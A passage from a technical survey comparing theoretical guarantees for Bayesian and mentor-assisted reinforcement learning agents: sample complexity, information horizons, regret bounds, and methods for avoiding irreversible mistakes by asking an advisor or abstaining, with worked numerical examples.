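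These steps take place in simulation. For each episode, the algorithm draws a model from the prior and trains on it, and it produces a finished policy before the real task begins. The theorem therefore bounds computation, whereas the results for BEB and BOLT bound mistakes in the real environment.

The covering number plays the same role as it does for belief points, but the cover must also include the actions and the model posterior, which adds a dimension for every model after the first. With only two possible models, 26 states and 5 actions, keeping the error to at most 1 in the running example requires points 140 times as dense as the belief points were when the planner's error reached 1. The formula then allows about 7 × 10¹⁹ far-from-optimal steps (own calculation).

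Part of this is avoidable. Lee and colleagues prove that the value function is smooth by assuming that Bayes' rule never moves two posteriors further apart, which is false in general. If two agents give model A probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, and then see something nine times as likely under A as under B, their probabilities become 0.5 and 0.08. The value function is still smooth, by the same argument that Pineau and colleagues use for state beliefs. That argument gives a slope of at most 20 in the example instead of the 400 in the paper's proof, so the points can be 20 times as far apart (own derivation).

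One of the paper's experiments tests the shortcut behind the Bayes risk. A robot has to enter one of two corners, but one contains a tiger, and the robot can learn which only by first going to the opposite wall. Bayes-CPACE scored 29, the same as a strong POMDP planner, while QMDP scored 0. Only the model is hidden here, so QMDP picks the action with the lowest Bayes risk, and the Bayes-risk agent would have the same problem unless its risk were high enough for it to ask the expert (own derivation).

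### Few mistakes can still be fatal

None of these counts limits the agent's risk, because each step is compared with the optimal policy from the agent's current state. Suppose a robot falls down the stairs on its first step and earns nothing afterwards. That step is a mistake with a loss of 20. The optimal policy can't earn anything from then on either, so every later step counts as optimal and the robot's sample complexity is 1.

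Another robot earns 0.9 per step instead of 1 for its first 1,000 steps, and then acts optimally. With ε = 1, it makes 987 mistakes, but its discounted loss is only 2. For a robot that falls later in its run, the steps leading up to the fall also count as mistakes, because the policy's value already includes the coming fall, but there are at most 59 of them (own calculations).

Kolter and Ng say that this way of counting avoids assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. It does so by not penalizing the agent for having ended up in a bad state.

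Optimism makes a fall more likely. Suppose the robot can turn back, which is worth 15, or go through an unfamiliar door. Behind the door is either a room worth 20 or a stairwell worth 0, and the robot can't leave either. With a flat prior, the average chance of reaching the room is one half, so the door is worth 10 and the Bayes-optimal agent turns back. BOLT adds 72 imaginary visits to the room, which raises the chance to 73/74 and the planned value to 19.7. It therefore goes through the door, which the theorem permits as one mistake. The Bayes-risk agent would turn back without asking the expert, because turning back has a risk of 0.6, compared with 5.6 for the door (own calculation).

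Steps that don't count as mistakes can still be unsafe, because ε = 1 allows the same 5% chance of losing everything as a risk threshold of 1.

Regret adds up the losses instead of counting mistakes, but it is not necessarily a safer measure. *EUBRL* defines regret as the sum of V*(sₜ) − V^Aₜ(sₜ) over all steps, and notes that low regret does not imply low sample complexity, or the reverse. An agent that is always 0.9 below the optimum makes no mistakes at ε = 1, but its regret grows by 0.9 every step. This form of regret also compares values from the agent's current state, so the robot at the bottom of the stairs adds nothing to it.

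### How long the uncertainty lasts

Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, measure the difficulty of the problem rather than the performance of an algorithm. They assume a finite set of possible models that includes the true one. A policy's information horizon is the first step by which the agent is certain of the true model, whatever it has observed. The problem's information horizon, I, is the longest of any policy. If the prior is already certain, I is 1.

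Once the agent has identified the model, it needs only that model's optimal policy. A planner can therefore solve each model separately in advance and consider the posterior only for the first I steps. For a 100-step task with I = 5, this removes about 95% of the most demanding part of the computation (own calculation).

I is infinite in many ordinary problems, because the definition makes it infinite if even one policy can fail to learn the truth. A robot that stands still may learn nothing, and one that falls down the stairs may never find out what was in the other rooms. Noisy observations also make I infinite, because they can delay learning under every policy. If a sensor is right 80% of the time, conflicting readings can keep the agent uncertain for any number of steps, though this becomes very unlikely as the number grows.

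Arumugam and Singh suggest rounding the posterior to a finite set of points, so that an agent that is nearly certain counts as certain. If every posterior is within a distance δ of such a point, the error in the value at step h of a task of H steps is at most 2δ(H − h)(H − h + 1). Here δ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Rounding makes planning finite but doesn't necessarily make the information horizon finite. To make it finite with the 80% sensor and even odds at the start, the planner would have to treat a probability of 0.8 as certainty, which requires a δ of about 0.2. With that δ, the error bound for a 20-step task is 152, although the largest possible total reward is 20 (own calculation). For such problems, a time by which the agent is probably almost certain would be a more useful measure.

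### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers bound Bayesian regret, the regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) does this for tasks with unbounded, continuous states. It compares the agent with the optimal policy for the environment drawn, so even the Bayes-optimal agent has regret. In the example with the untried option, that agent loses 5 with probability 0.1, so its expected regret is 0.5 (own calculation).

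These bounds often depend on how uncertain the agent is about the best policy. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) studies a learner that starts with advice from a scientific model of its problem. The paper's lower bound on regret grows with the square root of the entropy that remains after the advice, and a method that acts on models drawn from the posterior nearly achieves it. Advice that removes three quarters of the entropy therefore halves the bound. The paper defines sample complexity as the number of rounds until the mean regret is below ε. If the mean regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, the same advice cuts the sample complexity to a quarter (own derivation).

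Such bounds can be as loose as the older ones. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) applies one to an online retail agent that learns over 500 selling seasons. The bound is about 660,000, while the actual regret averaged over the prior is 109. The paper says its bound "rules out freezing but forecasts little".

*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) counts the samples a learner needs before it can stop and name a policy. For very small failure probabilities δ, the expected number grows in proportion to log(1/δ), with a factor that depends on the environment. This count doesn't measure how much the learner loses while gathering the samples.

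*Beyond Markovian* (2025) compares the values of a Bayes-adaptive policy and the best policy without memory on a binary tree, where one unknown leaf holds a reward of 1 and the agent can return to the root from any leaf. The Bayes-adaptive policy rules out each empty leaf and tries another, so it always finds the reward. The paper gives the best policy without memory a return of only 1/2ᵀ for a tree of depth T. This seems to hold only if that policy stops at its first leaf, since a policy that kept returning to the root and choosing branches at random would also find the reward eventually (own derivation). In a tree of depth 10, the Bayes-adaptive policy may visit 1,023 empty leaves before it finds the reward. This is a sensible way to learn only because empty leaves do the agent no harm.

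## Guarantees when some mistakes cannot be undone

Suppose a robot faces two identical doors. One leads to a room worth 20 and the other to a stairwell worth 0, and the robot can't leave either. If it takes the left door with probability p, its average loss is 20(1 − p) when the room is on the left and 20p when the room is on the right. Whatever p is, one of these losses is at least 10 (own calculation). Experience doesn't help, because the robot can only find out what is behind a door by going through it.

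Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can't ignore an untried action, because it may be the best one, but it can't risk taking it either. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar pair of environments and concludes that every algorithm has regret proportional to the length of the run in at least one of them.

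Agents that are sure to eventually find the best policy do especially badly in dangerous environments. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless it can get nearly the maximum reward forever, every event either happens or moves permanently out of its reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, and a robot unable to destroy itself could do very little.

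Most guarantees rely on assumptions that avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some researchers assume that the environment restarts after each task, and others that the agent can get from any state to any other. Many guarantees, including the PAC-MDP bounds, measure regret only from the agent's current state. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such measures explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. A designer can also supply prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy known to be safe. The remaining option is to let the agent ask for outside help. In the door example, even odds give each door a Bayes risk of 10, so the Bayes-risk agent asks the expert, and one answer is enough for it to choose a door.

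### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's agent sees the state and knows the reward in each state, but not how its actions change the state. It has N hypotheses, one of which is true, and initially considers them equally likely. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities and how the advisor behaves. At each step the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor. If it delegates, the advisor takes an action, and the agent observes the action and the new state.

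The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- He never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run, as γ approaches 1. In other words, he never enters a trap.
- He takes an action that is optimal for long-term planning with a probability greater than ε.

The agent then works as follows:

1. Every T steps, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts a policy that is optimal if that hypothesis is true.
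2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action counts as safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its posterior after every step and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η.
4. If it drops the hypothesis it is following, it takes any action that counts as safe until the T steps are over, and delegates if there is none.

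Without the third step, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the agent delegating. Dropping that hypothesis is a risk because it may be the true one. Averaged over the N hypotheses, the probability of dropping the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1). The agent can't enter a trap as long as it keeps the true hypothesis, so the same bound applies to the probability that it ever enters one (own derivation). The Bayes-risk rule has no such bound for a whole run.

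#### The two bounds

Kosoy states regret as a share of the largest possible total, which means multiplying the discounted loss by 1 − γ. Averaged over the hypotheses, it is at most

C · [ηN + τ/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + (1 − γ)T ln N · (1/ε + |A|) / η²]

Here C is a constant that Kosoy doesn't specify, |A| is the number of actions, and τ is roughly the most reward that one recoverable mistake can lose. The four terms have separate causes:

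- ηN covers the chance of dropping the true hypothesis.
- τ/T covers the poor position the agent may be in at the end of each interval of T steps.
- The square root covers reward lost by following wrong hypotheses.
- The last term covers delegation, since the advisor may act poorly.

The probability of more than K delegations is at most

C · [ηN + ln N · (1/ε + |A|) / (Kη)]

The proof uses the same kind of information argument as the bound on expert queries above. When the agent delegates, hypotheses with a total probability of at least η give different predictions from the rest about what the advisor might do, so his action gives the agent information on the order of ηε.

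The bound on delegations grows faster than the logarithm of N, because η has to be well below 1/N to keep the term ηN from making both bounds useless. With 100 hypotheses, five actions, an ε of 0.1 and a target of 0.05 for ηN, η is 0.0005 and the number of delegations is on the order of 138,000, leaving out C. The information bound for the Bayes-risk agent, (L/ξ) ln N, gives 92 queries for 100 models that differ only in their rewards (own calculations). The numbers differ partly because Kosoy's agent delegates over a danger of 1 in 2,000, while the Bayes-risk agent accepts a 1 in 20 chance of losing everything. A single action by an advisor who may choose well only 10% of the time also provides much less information than a perfect expert's answer.

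To balance the terms as γ approaches 1, Kosoy shrinks η as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and increases T as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The normalized regret then falls as (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the effective horizon 16 times as long therefore halves the share of reward lost and doubles the number of delegations. Both bounds grow slightly faster than N^(3/2) and now hold for each hypothesis separately instead of on average.

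The regret bound is useful only when the horizon is extremely long. With 10 hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1, C = 1 and τ as small as possible, reducing the normalized regret to 0.1 takes an effective horizon of about 350 billion steps (own calculation). The agent also has to be set up for a particular γ in advance.

#### How good the advisor has to be

Unlike the expert in Doshi-Velez and colleagues' work, Kosoy's advisor can act poorly most of the time, and the agent still approaches the optimal policy. An agent that always delegated would not approach it, because an advisor who chose randomly among safe actions could meet both conditions.

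However, the advisor must never make a fatal mistake. If he steps towards the stairs even once, the agent gives zero probability to every hypothesis in which he never does so, and the step may then count as safe under every remaining hypothesis (own derivation). The Bayes-risk agent only lowers the weights of its models, so it can recover if later answers are correct.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

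Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many hypotheses and states, at the price of having no finite bounds on performance. Their agent starts with a countable class of world-models that contains the true environment, and a countable class of models of its mentor. A world-model can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so it can also describe an environment with hidden states. The agent observes its rewards. At each step it does the following:

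1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they hold more than a share β of the posterior.
2. It finds the policy with the highest value in the worst of these models. This value is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model from its posteriors and computes how much that mentor would earn in that world.
4. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is 0, it defers to the mentor. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

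The choice of β matters in much the same way as the level of value-at-risk. In the hard case from the running example, an action loses all 20 in a model with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise. Suppose one other model has the remaining probability of 0.96. An agent with β = 0.95 then plans with that model alone and normally takes the action. An agent with β = 0.97 also considers the dangerous model, in which the action is worth 0, so it prefers any action with a better worst case (own calculation).

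Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches 0. They compare the two policies from the agent's current position, so this result alone would not rule out an irreversible mistake, such as a fall down the stairs. Protection against such mistakes comes from a separate theorem about unprecedented events.

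#### The guarantee on unprecedented events

Take any event that has never happened, such as a robot falling down the stairs. Let w_E be the prior probability of a world-model that matches the true environment until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E

the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own action. (Cohen and Hutter write w_E as the prior probability of the truth times a constant that depends on the event.)

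Until the event happens, the agent's data can't distinguish this grim model from the truth, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. The probability of the truth may fall for a while through bad luck, but the chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. So if β is close enough to 1, the agent probably never stops considering the grim model. Any policy that causes the event then has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent chooses another policy or, if every policy has a value of 0, defers to the mentor.

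The designer doesn't have to define the event or even think of it. It is enough that a computer could check for it within the time and memory limits that define the class of world-models. If the mentor wouldn't cause the event, it probably never happens.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w_E is one in a million and the designer wants a 95% guarantee, the agent has to consider models that together hold all but 5 parts in 100 million of its posterior probability (own calculation). Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long period before the agent takes over, which could raise the probability of the truth, and with it w_E.

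The theorem also applies to harmless and welcome events, so a very pessimistic agent may refuse useful innovations. A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent chooses the larger reward more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. Nobody can compute the agent's policy for realistic classes of world-models.

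*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* describes another mentored agent, Mentee, which defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. It also performs at least as well as the mentor in the limit. In simulations of a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents.

### Survival as a product of chances

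Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use no prior over environments. They define the payoff of an action as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these payoffs. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has a 61% chance of surviving 5,000 steps. To raise that to 95%, it has to be 99.999% safe at each step (own calculation).

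Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach 0 as the planned number of steps T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor also approaches 0. The agent never observes payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

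#### Why asking rarely is not enough

They first prove that, in general, the worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of queries grows more slowly than T. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The proof divides the range into many sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The danger is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at the edges, so the agent can't learn anything about the next section from the expert's answer in this one. The agent never queries the expert in most sections, so it has to guess there.

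Suppose a run has a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times, so at least 9,000 sections have no query. If the danger of the wrong action differs between two situations by at most the distance between them, a wrong guess causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000 (own calculation).

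#### Local generalization

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One suitable measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best possible learner may have to make when an opponent chooses the situations. This number must be finite. The sections in the proof above violate this condition because the mentor can follow any pattern of safe actions across them.

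The agent also has to be able to transfer what it learns between similar situations. Write x for the current situation, x′ for an earlier one, π(x) for the mentor's action and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a. The assumption, called local generalization, is

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

When the agent reuses the mentor's answer from an earlier situation, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most L times the distance between the two situations. (L is a slope here, not the largest possible loss as in the bounds on queries.) The agent doesn't need to know L, but it has to measure the distance from its current situation to those in which it has asked the mentor.

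The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and updates the weights with the mentor's answers on randomly chosen steps. Before taking an action, it also finds the nearest situation in which the mentor named that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor what to do. Learning the policy keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the danger of each mistake. When situations have n dimensions, the regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to a logarithmic factor, and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

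### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to environments with infinitely many states, in which the agent's actions determine where it goes next. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn in his own run from the same start. If the agent goes to Hell on its first step and the mentor goes to Heaven, the regret is T − 1. A proof in three steps, called reductions, turns an ordinary learning algorithm into one with a guarantee for this setting:

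1. Take an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's action when it sees the right answer at every step. If it sees the answer on a random sample of about k steps out of T, its bound on mistakes grows by a factor of T/k.
2. Follow this algorithm in familiar situations and ask the mentor whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than ε away. Each mistake then adds at most Lε to the total risk of catastrophe.
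3. Multiply the bound on this total risk by T + 1. The result limits the reward lost over the run, and the algorithm needs no further change.

The final step works because the agent can lose reward in only two ways, by acting worse than the mentor in the states it visits or by reaching worse states than the mentor would. To bound the second loss, the proof uses payoffs that reflect the transition probabilities. The same algorithm protects against every choice of payoffs that satisfies local generalization, so it also keeps the agent's states close to the mentor's.

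With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), both the regret and the number of queries grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithms. For a million steps in one dimension, k is about 31,600 and ε is 0.001. If the policy class has Littlestone dimension 1 and L = 1, the bounds work out as follows (own calculations):

- The learner makes at most one mistake with full feedback, so at most about 32 with feedback on 3% of the steps.
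- The total added risk of catastrophe is at most 32 × 0.001, or about 3%.
- The lost reward is at most about 32,000 out of a possible million.
- The agent asks on the order of 34,000 times.

With ten dimensions, the same formulas give a total risk of 53% and more queries than steps. Bringing the query rate down to 1% takes about 10⁸ steps in one dimension and 10⁴⁴ in ten, ignoring constants (own calculations). Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions and suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it doesn't have to query the whole space.

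They list other obstacles to practical use. The agent has to see the full state and recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which remains a major open problem. How a situation is described also matters. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly for spots larger than 3 mm on an X-ray, a description by size alone would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 mm as nearly the same.

### What a prior buys and costs

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues gave two reasons for avoiding Bayesian inference. The prior must include the true environment or something close to it, and the agent must be able to compute the posterior. A finite list of environments makes the computation possible but is unrealistic for many real problems. They still thought it was too early to abandon the Bayesian approach.

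A good prior lets the agent draw conclusions about situations unlike any it has asked about. If all its models treat stairs alike, one answer about one staircase protects it on all the others. An agent that relies on distance has to ask again whenever a staircase looks different. It also asks in an unfamiliar room where no action could do harm, while the Bayes-risk agent asks only if a mistake might do harm (own examples).

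However, the guarantee depends on the prior, and the flat prior used in the 2012 experiments is a poor choice when there are traps. Like the evenly spread experience in the test of Theorem 6.6, it makes every next state equally likely on average, so an agent with no data calculates that it would lose roughly one step's reward by falling. It also gives zero probability to models in which the robot can never leave the bottom of the stairs (own derivation). By contrast, Cohen and Hutter's class of world-models includes one in which the unprecedented event ends all reward.

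### Declining to act when there is no expert

The more recent *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no expert to ask and can either commit to an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The policy works well in the most familiar situation, and its rewards in any two situations differ by at most L times the distance between them.

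This makes it possible to limit a loss in advance. If the reward in the most familiar situation is 0.5 and L is 0.1, committing at a distance of 15 can lose at most 1 on average (own calculation). Liaw and Plaut's agent experiments only within a trusted region around the most familiar situation, and this region is larger for longer runs. Within it, the agent commits unless its evidence already shows that committing is harmful. If situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's expected regret grows more slowly than T. The bound depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

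They also prove that some caution is necessary but not always enough. If the average distance from the familiar case is infinite, an agent that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret. If every situation in a run of T steps lies at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, because the agent has nowhere safe to experiment.

Earlier methods with a safe fallback usually assume that the harm in one step is bounded and that the fallback has a known safety margin. Liaw and Plaut's method needs neither assumption, but it does require that abstaining is safe. This is true for a robot that can stay where it is in front of two doors, but not for a car moving at speed.

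### The guarantees compared

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The entry for the Bayes-risk rule uses the running example and assumes the agent knows its risks exactly.

| Method | States | Prior | Expert | Traps | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-risk rule | Finite, hidden | Over transitions, observations and rewards | Names the best action | Accepts up to a 5% chance of losing everything per decision | At most ξ/(1 − γ) in total, against the optimal policy | (L/ξ) ln N if N models differ only in rewards |
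| Kosoy | Finite, visible | N equally likely hypotheses | Avoids all traps, acts optimally with probability above ε | Chance over the run at most η(N − 1) | (1 − γ)^(1/4), normalized, against the optimal policy | (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |
| Cohen and Hutter | Any, including hidden | Countable class that contains the truth | Would not cause the event | Chance of causing an unprecedented event at most (1 − β)/w_E | No finite bound; matches the mentor from the current position | Probability approaches 0 |
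| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Infinite, visible | None, but a known policy class | Any; the agent approaches his safety | Total extra risk approaches 0 | T^(−1/(2n+1)), in chance of survival | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Infinite, visible | None, but a known policy class | Any; the agent approaches his reward | Count in full against the agent | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), against the mentor | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
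| Liaw and Plaut | Infinite, visible inputs | None | None, but abstaining is safe | Losses can be unlimited | Grows more slowly than T | None |

The Bayes-risk agent could use a version of Kosoy's test by asking the expert whenever an action leads to a trap in at least one of its sampled models. If an action is a trap with posterior probability q and the agent draws n independent models, the probability that it takes the action without asking and falls into the trap is q(1 − q)ⁿ. This is never more than about 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.72. If the agent considers only one action per decision and draws about 37,000 fresh models each time, its chance of falling into any trap this way in 5,000 decisions is at most 5%. Choosing among five actions requires at most five times as many models for the same bound (own derivation).

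Limiting the same danger through the risk threshold took about 58 billion models, because the agent had to estimate a tiny average loss accurately. Here the agent only has to notice that a trap is possible. However, it would make more queries, since it would often ask about dangers as small as 1 in 37,000, and it would need a prior that allows for traps.
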